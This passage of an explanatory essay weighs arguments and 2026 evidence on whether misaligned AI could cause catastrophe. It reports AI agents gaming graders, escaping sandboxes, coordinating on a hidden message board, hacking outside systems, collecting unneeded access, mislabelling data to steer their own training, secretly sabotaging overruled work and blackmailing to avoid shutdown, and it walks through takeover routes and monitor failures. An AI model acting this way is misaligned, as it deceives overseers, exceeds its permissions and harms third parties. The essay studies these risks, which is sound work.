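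Their forecasts then moved earlier. In April, Kokotajlo brought his median date for an automated coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August he gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that they all now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

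The main reason for this last change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speedup by November. When they kept only the model runs that matched METR's figure, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

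A forecaster should change his mind after seeing something that was very unlikely under his model, so the revision isn't a sign of bad faith or panic. But the main evidence behind it is thin. METR wouldn't have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and it disclosed that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. If the true figure is near the bottom of that range, the biggest reason for the new dates is much weaker. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the overall conclusion.

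### How other forecasts have fared

"AI 2027" predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year. Other forecasters underestimated progress. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would stay below roughly 40. Seven weeks later Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. The confidence interval for that result ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she could have been wrong to conclude this, but November's figure of about a work week suggests that she was right.

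Cotra came third out of 421 people in a survey that asked for forecasts of AI in 2025. Epoch AI compared the respondents' median answers with what happened.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
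| Simple computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on test scores and badly on effects in the wider world, where they had less data to extrapolate. Most found the survey through the social media account and newsletter of the AI Digest, which ran it, so they weren't a neutral sample. Half expected AI to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Despite these high expectations, they underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half.

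Their record is weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later, because the two groups disagree less about next year's test scores than about what high scores mean. A forecaster can therefore get every row in the table right and still misjudge the arrival of AGI by thirty years.

Sarma and colleagues make a similar criticism of the whole field: nobody can check how well forecasters do at predicting AGI, because none of those forecasts has come true yet. Some have failed, including Good's guess that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in the twentieth century. Sarma and colleagues do find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they think that this agreement strengthens the signal. It would strengthen it more if the methods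 were really independent, but many of the people behind them read the same charts and one another's forecasts. (The RAND team had LLMs write most of its first draft, and then had to remove citations to papers that didn't exist.)

### Acting before anyone knows the date

Suppose that a safety measure costs C, and that having it in place when AGI arrives would prevent a loss of L. If p is the chance that AGI arrives before people could put the measure in place by starting later, then starting now is worth it when

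p × L > C

or when p is greater than C/L. If the loss is a thousand times the cost, a chance of 0.1% is enough. This is why a small chance of early AGI can justify alignment research, which is cheap compared with the AI industry. It justifies a long halt less easily, because C then includes the medicines and other benefits that people would have to wait for.

Acting early also has less obvious drawbacks. Researchers who start before anyone knows what the first AGI will look like may prepare for the wrong design. LeCun's comparison with asking about turbojet safety in 1930 is sound on this point. A pause that ends before dangerous systems are close would give researchers extra time when they know least about how to use it. Officials who act on a forecast that proves wrong may also find it harder to be taken seriously the next time.

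How much a late start matters depends on how long preparation takes. Soares's illustrative figure is twenty years. By the panel's rough probabilities, there is about a one in three chance that AGI arrives before the work is finished if people start now and finish in 2046, and nearly a one in two chance if they wait ten years and finish in 2056. On the dates that Lifland and colleagues now give, a twenty-year programme would finish far too late even if it started now. They therefore call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, while someone who accepts the panel's dates could reasonably put research first.

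Sarma and colleagues at RAND think governments should prepare for early AGI without waiting for forecasters to agree, just as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without settling how likely it is. Some measures can start later. Help for displaced workers can follow changes in the job market, for example, but security measures need to keep up with what AI can do.

They also suggest agreeing in advance on signs that would rule out a relaxed schedule. One is AI that can complete software projects that take several weeks on its own, and another is AI doing more than half of AI research. METR's trend puts two-week tasks one doubling away, although METR's tasks are tidier than real projects. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude was about halfway to the second sign in August. Officials who wait for either sign before planning may have only months left to plan.

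## Whether capable systems would pursue goals nobody chose

According to Premise 3 of the plain argument, nobody can reliably choose a powerful AI's goals or check what they are. A critic can accept that and still ask why the goals would turn out wrong. In this debate, a "goal" usually means an outcome that a system's behaviour keeps leading towards despite obstacles. A chess program has a goal in this sense without feeling anything.

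### Training rewards behaviour

Suppose a company uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to repair faulty software. The agent reads the code, changes it and submits the result. A grading program then runs a set of tests and gives a reward R, which is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The training program changes each weight w by

η × R × ∂(log P)/∂w

where P is the probability that the model gave to the actions it took, and η is again the step size. This makes the actions that led to a pass more likely next time. Nothing in the formula measures why the agent took those actions, or whether the software now works.

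The agent could pass by repairing the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. Suppose the task is hard, so honest attempts pass 1% of the time, while cheats pass 50% of the time. Suppose also that 1% of attempts are cheats at first. Out of 10,000 attempts, 99 honest ones and 50 cheats earn the reward. If each approach's share of the next round's attempts matched its share of the rewards, cheats would rise from 1% of attempts to 34% after one round of training and 96% after two. Real training takes much smaller steps, but it also makes cheats more common.

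If graders only withheld the reward when they spotted cheating, they would have to catch more than 98% of successful cheats to reverse this trend. On an easier task, which honest attempts pass 60% of the time, cheating would become less common even without checks. Models are therefore most likely to learn cheating from tasks that are nearly or completely impossible.

This problem is older than LLMs. *AGI doesn't need understanding* describes GenProg, a program meant to repair faulty software. It learned to delete the files containing the correct outputs and to produce no output itself.

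Developers can hope to catch that kind of cheating, but an unintended goal is harder to spot if it produces good behaviour throughout training. The table shows what three software agents with different goals would do.

| Situation | Goal: working software | Goal: tests that pass | Goal: a recorded pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can alter the tests, and they are thorough | Repairs the fault | Repairs the fault | Repairs the fault |
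| The tests miss part of the fault | Repairs all of it | Repairs the tested part | Repairs the tested part |
| The agent can edit the tests | Leaves them alone | Weakens them | Weakens them |
| The agent can edit the score | Leaves it alone | Leaves it alone | Changes it |

If training includes only the first situation, all three agents earn the same rewards, so training doesn't favour one over another. Developers can add the other situations once they think of them, but they can't safely stage every situation that matters, such as a real opportunity to escape human control.

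A trained system can keep its skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated it by training a program on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program still played skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. Moving the coin in about 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, so a little unambiguous training can help a lot if developers know what to vary.

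### OpenAI's agents and the test scorer

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with a test called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a flaw in a program and retrieve secret data as proof. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents offline and separate from each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents got around those controls, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised part of OpenAI's own research network.

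METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour without payment from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Within four hours the agents found a way to work out the correct answer to any task. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and wrongly concluded that the automatic scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked, so they could trick or tamper with it. OpenAI was using a version of the scorer that didn't check for cheating, so this effort didn't improve the agents' scores.

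Nobody at OpenAI chose "satisfy the scorer by any means" as a goal, but it describes much of what the agents did and is close to the last column of the table. OpenAI found a possible cause in training. Attempts to find hidden files and probe the limits of the system became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and training then reinforced them. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. This fits the worked example, in which cheating has the largest advantage where honest work almost never succeeds.

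Some agents read the message board and refused to take part. One stopped because it thought running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as permission, although no person had given any.

OpenAI's testing was careless. The company hadn't applied the safeguards it uses for its public products. When it later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and control software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one OpenAI team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't understand its significance.

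Newport blames the race between companies for the incident, but carelessness in July can't be the whole explanation. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI's agents escaped again in September, after the company had improved its security, and that it paused training for a second time.

The incident is weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents misunderstood the scorer, got in each other's way and left a long record of what they were doing. Greenblatt says they rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. More than 7% of the transcripts contained deliberately false records of commands, but those the investigators saw were small trials and easy to notice. A far more capable system with the same goal could do more damage, but the incident doesn't show whether such a system would have that goal, or a goal that lasted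 beyond a single test.

### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic found four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside company. The company told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The four cases involved seven runs, each with one agent working alone.

Anthropic is most concerned about Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded malicious software to a public library that programmers around the world use. Fifteen systems installed the software. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. Researchers restarted it from different points in the transcript and changed the evidence it was given. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect on its actions, but it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous.

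Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but in most reruns it continued. In the fourth case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

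Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to avoid oversight. These cases are therefore poor evidence of hidden goals, but better evidence that training can produce a model that interprets facts in whatever way lets it carry on. This tendency makes a model's goals harder to check. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it concluded from that reasoning that no real harm was taking place.

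The company says the incidents wouldn't have happened if the tests had been offline as intended. It first described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, then withdrew that judgement because it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another case, which a configuration error can't explain because the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a test. The model took a series of unauthorised actions. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

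Some evidence suggests that training can reduce the problem. In a simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this result because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that the test was a simulation. A superintelligence would presumably be better at telling a simulation from the real internet, but whether it would stop when the internet was real depends on its goals, which none of these tests can measure.

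### Why different goals can lead to the same steps

An unintended goal might still be harmless. An AI that aimed only at tidy spreadsheets, for example, seems unlikely to threaten anyone. The usual reply is Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence, which holds that most goals give a system reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

Let q be the chance that an AI achieves its goal if it keeps running, and r the chance if people switch it off. Let V be the weight that the goal has in its planning, and K the cost of resisting shutdown on the same scale. An AI that chooses the plan with the best expected result will resist if

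(q − r) × V > K

The formula is the same whether the goal is tidy spreadsheets or a cure for cancer. A similar formula applies to resources, with q − r replaced by the improvement that more money or computing power would bring.

The argument that an AI would resist shutdown and seek resources depends on several assumptions. The AI's goal has to extend beyond the moment when people would switch it off. A system that aims only to translate one page loses nothing if people shut it down afterwards. The AI also has to understand that shutdown would affect its goal, and expect that resisting would work. Extra resources have to keep helping it achieve the goal, which they may not if the goal is to make a single cup of coffee. And the AI can't have another goal that outweighs the benefit of resisting or gaining resources. If it gives enough weight to staying within the limits that people set, it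 won't resist even when it could easily win. Many alignment researchers are trying to build systems like that.

The July incident fits part of the thesis. Some of OpenAI's agents collected passwords and access that their own tasks didn't need, because these might be useful to the group. But others deliberately ended their own runs to find out how the scorer worked. The formula allows for this, since an agent has no reason to avoid shutdown if ending its run helps achieve its goal. Self-preservation therefore depends on an agent's goals and circumstances, rather than being an instinct that comes with intelligence.

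Experiments have produced clearer cases of resistance. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) recall their finding from the previous year that models in invented scenarios would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. They add that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misaligned behaviour in those tests.

### Whether LLMs only predict

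Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that LLMs don't have goals. Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as predicting and steering the world. The review objects that this definition assumes their conclusion, because it makes steering part of being intelligent. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a traffic jam without being able to clear it. The review describes LLMs as "prediction without steering". It acknowledges that companies build agents out of LLMs, but says the parts that set goals and make plans are "crafted, not grown", using traditional techniques that people can understand.

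The review is right that prediction doesn't imply steering. Its description fits a model trained only to predict text, but not the agents of 2026. In these agents, the hand-written software around the LLM mostly passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. The model chooses what to try next, and reinforcement learning has shaped those choices. No engineer at OpenAI designed the message board. Unauthorised communication became more common during training, and the company believes it developed from exercises in which agents were allowed to work together.

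The hand-written parts still matter, as the hundredfold reduction with ChatGPT's control software shows. Developers can limit what a model can reach, whatever its goals. But these limits are least reliable against a model that is good at finding security flaws.

Reason also points out that markets predict and steer, and have made people richer, even though nobody fully understands or controls them. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every system people don't understand is dangerous. But markets respond to what people will pay for, so human wishes are part of how they work. The dispute about AI is over whether developers can give human wishes a similar role in AI systems.

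### Whether an AI has to want anything

The newsletter Changing Lanes makes a narrower objection in its *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares. The reviewer finds many of their arguments strong, but says they never show that a capable AI must come to want things. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a robotaxi flexible enough to find its way around any city must want to arrive. The reviewer answers that the taxi goes around a closed road because its design produces that output from that input, just as a chess program's design makes it defend its queen. On this view, an AI that doesn't want anything has nothing to misalign and no reason to resist shutdown.

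Rob Bensinger of MIRI has argued that the danger doesn't depend on self-awareness. He asks people to imagine picking a random plan from all those that would achieve some extremely ambitious technological goal, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. Most of those plans, he says, would involve gathering as many resources as possible and removing threats, so carrying one out would probably kill everyone, whether or not the system that produced it wanted anything.

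The chess program supports Bensinger here, because it will take your queen whether or not it wants to. But his argument also assumes that AI plans will resemble random ones, and developers train AI on human writing and reward it for plans that people like. A weaker form of the reviewer's objection also holds, because being good at reaching goals is different from protecting one particular goal. A taxi can plan a route around a closed road without stopping its engineers from changing the destination. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that skill at reaching goals leads a system to protect the goal it has.

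The reviewer has since added a note about an experiment that he thinks may show the beginnings of this. Lynch and colleagues collected 18 transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as one to help with mass surveillance. They asked other models to label whether Claude had followed its instructions, and the correct answer was always no. Each model made 90 judgements under each version of the prompt.

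When the prompt said that developers would use "non-compliant" transcripts to train future models not to behave that way, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. That rate fell to 3.3% when the prompt said they would use "compliant" transcripts instead. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated consequences. With the first prompt, GPT-5.5 was wrong 11.1% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.1%, although the researchers had picked topics that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

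Clearer instructions with a stricter definition of "non-compliant" reduced the error rate of another model, Claude Mythos Preview, from 85.6% to 6.7%, although it often declined to give a label. In a separate test with the original definition, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time even though it was explicitly allowed to decline.

Opus 4.8 was choosing labels for their effects, which is steering in Reason's sense, although the reviewer calls this "not yet a goal". The values involved weren't alien, since most people would also object to mass surveillance, and Anthropic would probably endorse that objection. But it led Opus 4.8 to influence its own training without permission, which Anthropic's published principles for Claude forbid.

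In a second experiment, Lynch and colleagues put 12 models into a fictional research project whose leaders had overruled the AI's ethical objections. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Of the other 11 models, only one did anything similar in secret, and only once. In 12 of its runs, Gemini's output mentioned that the situation might be a test, so it may behave differently in real use. The large difference between models is evidence against the idea that any capable AI must behave this way.

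### Evolution and the number of possible goals

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but it produced people who use contraception. They argue that training an AI to be helpful could similarly produce a system that pursues a different goal.

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) criticises a related argument, which uses evolution to predict that AI will suddenly become far more capable, as humanity did. Most of what an animal learned in its lifetime died with it. Human ability rose sharply when people began to use culture to pass on much more of what they had learned. AI training already stores what it learns in the network's weights, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same jump. His critics reply that other animals also pass on learned behaviour, and that explaining one jump doesn't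 make evolution irrelevant to AI.

The comparison between evolution and training is similarly weakened when it is about goals, because evolution could act only on genes, whereas developers can reward particular actions, examine the result and try again. People's use of contraception shows that selection for reproduction can produce minds with other aims, but not how often training will do so.

Another argument would supply that missing probability by counting the kinds of system that training could produce. Carlsmith considers how it applies to scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can pursue other goals later. A schemer could earn high rewards with almost any long-term goal, while an honest system needs a fairly specific one. The conclusion is that training will probably produce a schemer, because there are more possible schemers than honest systems.

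Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn to add. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Only one set of answers is right for all 100 million, but the number of sets that are right for the 992 has more than 430 million digits. If training picked one of those sets at random, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. Researchers can find solutions that fail this way by rewarding a network for wrong answers on new problems, but ordinary training avoids them.

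Belrose and Pope object to the assumption that every possibility is equally likely. Applied carelessly, it gives any event a 50% chance, since the event either happens or doesn't. They conclude that, without this assumption, there is very little reason to worry about scheming.

Their criticism defeats the strict version of the argument, but their conclusion goes too far, because removing a bad reason to expect scheming doesn't show that scheming is unlikely. Carlsmith told them that he finds a looser version more convincing. In that version, there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight. This can support only the claim that AI might scheme.

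The comparison with addition is also limited because researchers can notice when a network has learned the wrong thing by checking its answers to new problems, but a schemer would pass that kind of check. Belrose and Pope say that training only has to produce good behaviour "in all scenarios they are likely to encounter". For a superintelligence, those could include scenarios that nobody has been able to test.

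Belrose and Pope also regard goals as patterns of behaviour that a system learns in training, which makes them easier to predict than a random draw. The July incident partly supports this view. OpenAI's agents cheated in ways that resembled what training had reinforced, rather than pursuing an arbitrary goal, but training had reinforced something OpenAI didn't want.

If that is the usual pattern, the number of possible goals matters less than how well developers can judge what they are rewarding. OpenAI is increasingly using graders that reward a model for recognising a broken task and stopping. With such a grader, the software agent in the example could get some reward for an honest attempt at an impossible task. But unless the grader can identify which tasks are impossible, it will also reward the agent for giving up on tasks that are merely hard.

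## What would have to happen between misaligned AI and catastrophe

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents pursued a goal that nobody had chosen, which caused problems for Hugging Face but not a catastrophe. An unwanted goal leads to catastrophe only if the system can do something that people can't stop or reverse. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, which argues that hypothetical dangers shouldn't distract from present ones, asks what would have to happen for extinction by a rogue AI to become a realistic threat. Anyone who accepts premise 4 of the plain argument should be able to answer that question.

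### What a takeover would take

To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned AI would need access to computers that its developers don't control, money, computing power, and people or machines to act for it in the physical world. The people trying to stop it would also have to fail. Sable, the fictional AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, meets all these conditions in the plot summary in Scott Alexander's *Book Review*.

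| Requirement | How Sable meets it | What could get in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Copies its weights to outside computers | Better security at the developer |
| Resources | Steals cryptocurrency and rents computing power | Cloud companies that check their customers |
| People or machines | Recruits people who think it is their boyfriend, then builds automated factories | Slow construction, and recruits who talk |
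| Failure of defenders | Sabotages rival developers and makes itself essential to medicine | Rival AI systems, or an early shutdown |

Sable's need for people and machines slows it down most. If it killed everyone at the start, nobody would be left to maintain the data centres it runs on, so it spreads a disease that causes cancer, and people give it huge amounts of computing power to look for cures. An AI that relies on human electricians has a reason to keep them alive, but only until robots can do their work.

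Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk in *More Was Possible* (2025), doubts that intelligence alone could get an AI this far. In a comment under *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms's rebuttal of her review, she says the biologists she has asked are extremely sceptical of this kind of bioengineering. They think it would need many rounds of slow real-world experiments. She expects similar obstacles to persuasion and prediction. She thinks an AI's chance of taking over depends on the world it faces as well as on its ability, so AIs could far surpass human experts and still be unable to take over alone.

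Her objection is strong against the idea of a takeover within months. It is weaker against a patient AI, which could get companies to run the experiments as ordinary research, though these would still take years and give people time to notice what the AI was doing.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that the world is now so networked that no "kill switch" could stop a rogue model, as Semafor reported in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. That depends on how far the AI has spread. If it runs in only one data centre, cutting the power is enough. Once it has copied itself elsewhere, people have to find every copy, possibly while relying on the same networks.

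The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* compares human plans for containing a superintelligence to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. The reviewer, a parent, once worked out what had happened at home from the superglue on the floor and on a child's hands. Children can't hide evidence they don't recognize as evidence. Even a good plan might not help much, since people already run AI-written code on their own computers without supervision. But the comparison assumes an AI that plans better than people in general, and the reviewer expects today's projects to produce systems that are superintelligent only in some respects.

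Rival AIs could help by tracing stolen money or looking for unauthorised copies. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would have only one chance to get such a scheme right, and that thousands of superhuman AIs might all wait for a day when they could win. The July incident gives their reply some support, because hundreds of agents cooperated in the attack, although a few refused. A monitoring AI may well share the faults of the AI it watches if developers trained both in the same way.

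### Capability and power

The best-known case for expecting these obstacles to hold is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They distinguish an AI's capability from its power, which is its ability to change the world. They mainly compare AI to electricity. Factories took decades to gain much from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy too, however quickly laboratories improve it, with the slowest adoption where mistakes are dangerous.

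This slowness is also a safeguard. A business usually won't let an AI run something important until it has done well at something less important. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at small jobs long before anyone let it run a factory. On this view, society should prepare to withstand AI failures and misuse rather than try to prevent superintelligence.

Slow adoption limits only the power that people choose to give. OpenAI's agents took access to Hugging Face that nobody had given them. Developers also use their own models almost immediately, so an AI could have great influence over AI research while most hospitals were still running trials. Trying an AI on small jobs first would not reveal that it was misaligned if it behaved well in order to be trusted with larger ones.

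In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published the essay *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others from the "AI 2027" side. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved, that AI shouldn't control critical systems, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if it arrived in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about premise 2, whether anyone will build such a system soon.

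### Losing control without a fight

A takeover like Sable's involves theft, secrecy and an attack, but people could also give up control voluntarily. Alexander prefers the "AI 2027" scenario partly because its AI gains control of the economy gradually, as people hand it over for ordinary economic reasons. He thinks Sable's hacking is a response to critics from 2005, who said nobody would be foolish enough to connect a superintelligence to the internet or a factory. He now expects investors to compete to build automated factories for a superintelligence.

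Suppose an electricity company lets AI run its grid. In the first year, its engineers can switch the AI off and run the grid by hand. Twenty years later, those engineers have retired and the grid has become too complicated for anyone to run by hand. The company can still switch the AI off, but doing so would cause a blackout that nobody knows how to end. If the same thing happened in finance, farming and defence, people would keep the legal right to overrule AI but find it increasingly hard to use.

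Alexander also mentions a milder outcome, in which humanity fades into the background as kings and nobles did. Many of their descendants live comfortably, so losing power needn't mean death. But the parliaments that replaced kings were made up of people, who also needed food and clean air. A society run by AI would protect those things only if the AI systems cared about them or people still had enough power to insist.

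A gradual loss of control to AI gives people more chances to change course than a sudden takeover, but taking any of them means giving something up. For example, a company that keeps its engineers in practice has to pay salaries that its competitors no longer pay. There may also be no clear point at which control passes to AI.

### The first try that counts

Yudkowsky and Soares think that neither a slow rise in AI capabilities nor a long period of weaker systems would save people. They explain why in *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "Before" is the period when AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, and "After" is when it can. They argue that developers have to align AI Before, and that the alignment has to hold After, in conditions they could never safely test.

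They ask readers to imagine making a co-worker called Bob the dictator of their country. The readers could first make him mock dictator of a town to see whether he abuses his power. But Bob would know that the townspeople were watching and could still beat him up, so his good behaviour wouldn't show what he would do with an army.

Developers could test an AI by trying to fool it into thinking that it had a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on AIs that are easy enough to fool, and that the dangerous one won't be. A model's beliefs about its situation can strongly affect its behaviour, as they seemed to in the newer Claude models that did severe harm only when they had recognised a simulation. That pattern was reassuring, but it makes tests harder to interpret.

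Yudkowsky and Soares also give an example from physics. Newton's laws made very accurate predictions for two centuries, apart from small anomalies such as a drift in Mercury's orbit. The unexplained part of that drift is one degree in about 8,400 years. Yet the same laws would fail badly for a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine aliens who will destroy Earth if it botches an interstellar delivery, and a regulator who has to refuse permission for the delivery because of the drift in Mercury's orbit.

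The same example can support a more hopeful view. Engineers who use Newton's laws to send a probe to Mars need only tiny corrections, because the probe moves slowly compared with light. So a theory tested in one setting can work in another that isn't too different, and the danger depends on how much After differs from Before.

### Whether the argument assumes a jump

Collier objects that the "one shot" claim assumes, without saying so, that people can learn nothing from studying today's AI because superintelligence will be too different from it. She argues that people will have more than one shot if progress is continuous, even if it is fairly fast. The book covers the idea of a rapid jump in two sentences of its introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would go from the intelligence of a village idiot to that of Einstein in almost no time, but Collier points out that it has already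 spent years between the two.

She also thinks the book uses evidence selectively. Its best reason for expecting superintelligence is that today's AI is impressive and improving, yet it treats studies of today's AI as no help in making superintelligence safe. For example, it describes the hostile behaviour of "Sydney", an early persona of Microsoft's chatbot, but doesn't mention that later training techniques made such behaviour extremely rare. She agrees that those techniques may not work on much more capable systems.

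Harms replies that current work is relevant but insufficient. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted too late for more than one attempt to deflect it. Everything engineers already know about rockets would help with that one attempt. Similarly, people can learn from failing to control a weaker AI, but this doesn't give them experience with an AI that can defeat them.

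The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* skips the crucial period between roughly human-level AI and strong superintelligence. In his view, people would first have to align or control a system slightly below AGI, then use it to help align or control AGI, then use both to help with something stronger, so they wouldn't have to align a superintelligence by themselves. He made the argument in a review on X, and Rob Bensinger quotes parts of it in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

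Bensinger answers with an analogy to a ruler who says his general can't stage a coup because the general gets only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but one day it is large enough for a coup to succeed. If the ruler tests the general while a coup would certainly fail, he learns little about what the general will do once it could succeed.

Part of this dispute is about what counts as a "shot". If a shot is an attempt to align an AI that could kill everyone, people get only one, however slowly AI improves, but if it is any chance to learn from a mistake, gradual progress gives them many. Under either definition, it is unclear how much of what people learn before AI can kill everyone will still hold once it can.

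Alexander criticises Sable's sudden improvement, which comes from a new technique for using many chips at once. He thinks the technique looks invented to turn a gradual story into a sudden one. Bensinger says the scene was based on o3, an OpenAI model that had recently done surprisingly well on a set of abstract puzzles, and that advances of that size are common in the field. He also points out that Sable can't improve itself much until late in the story. Even so, Sable gains enough ability overnight to plan its escape, so the story doesn't show what would have happened if its developers had spent a year with a slightly weaker version.

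### Ten small steps or one large one

Suppose ten equal improvements separate today's AI from one that could take over, and each has a 10% chance of breaking whatever keeps the AI's goals aligned. If all ten come at once, the chance that nothing breaks is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that alignment fails is about 65%.

If the improvements come one at a time, developers can test the AI after each of the first nine. Suppose they catch a share d of the failures and repair those completely. The chance that the AI is misaligned when it becomes able to win is

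1 − [1 − 0.1 × (1 − d)]^9 × 0.9

The final 0.9 is for the tenth step, when a failure comes too late to repair.

| What happens | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| One large step | 65% |
| Ten steps, and developers catch no failures | 65% |
| Ten steps, and they catch half | 43% |
| Ten steps, and they catch nine in ten | 18% |
| The same, but the last step has a 60% chance of failure | 63% |

Gradual progress is no safer than a sudden jump if nobody catches the failures. Collier and MacAskill's argument therefore also requires developers to find most of the problems, fix them properly, and continue only after doing so. The last step must also resemble the earlier ones.

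Yudkowsky and Soares don't need a jump if an AI hides its failures, or if being able to win changes its behaviour. The last row represents Bensinger's general, whose final soldier matters far more than the one before. But even a 60% chance of failure at the last step is far from certainty. To conclude that everyone *will* die, they need failure at that step to be nearly certain, or earlier repairs to be nearly useless.

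The 10% figure is invented, and real steps wouldn't be equal or independent. Nobody knows the true value of d either, because developers can count only the failures they catch.

The speed of progress also matters, because repairs take time. MacAskill's best guess is that once AI fully automates AI research, a year will bring three to five years of progress at current rates. If each of the ten steps would take a year today, each would then take about two and a half to four months. He gives a 10% to 20% chance of a much larger intelligence explosion, which would leave even less time. He leans towards thinking that going faster now would be mildly good, because a shortage of computing power would then slow the explosion more, though he says he changes his mind about this.

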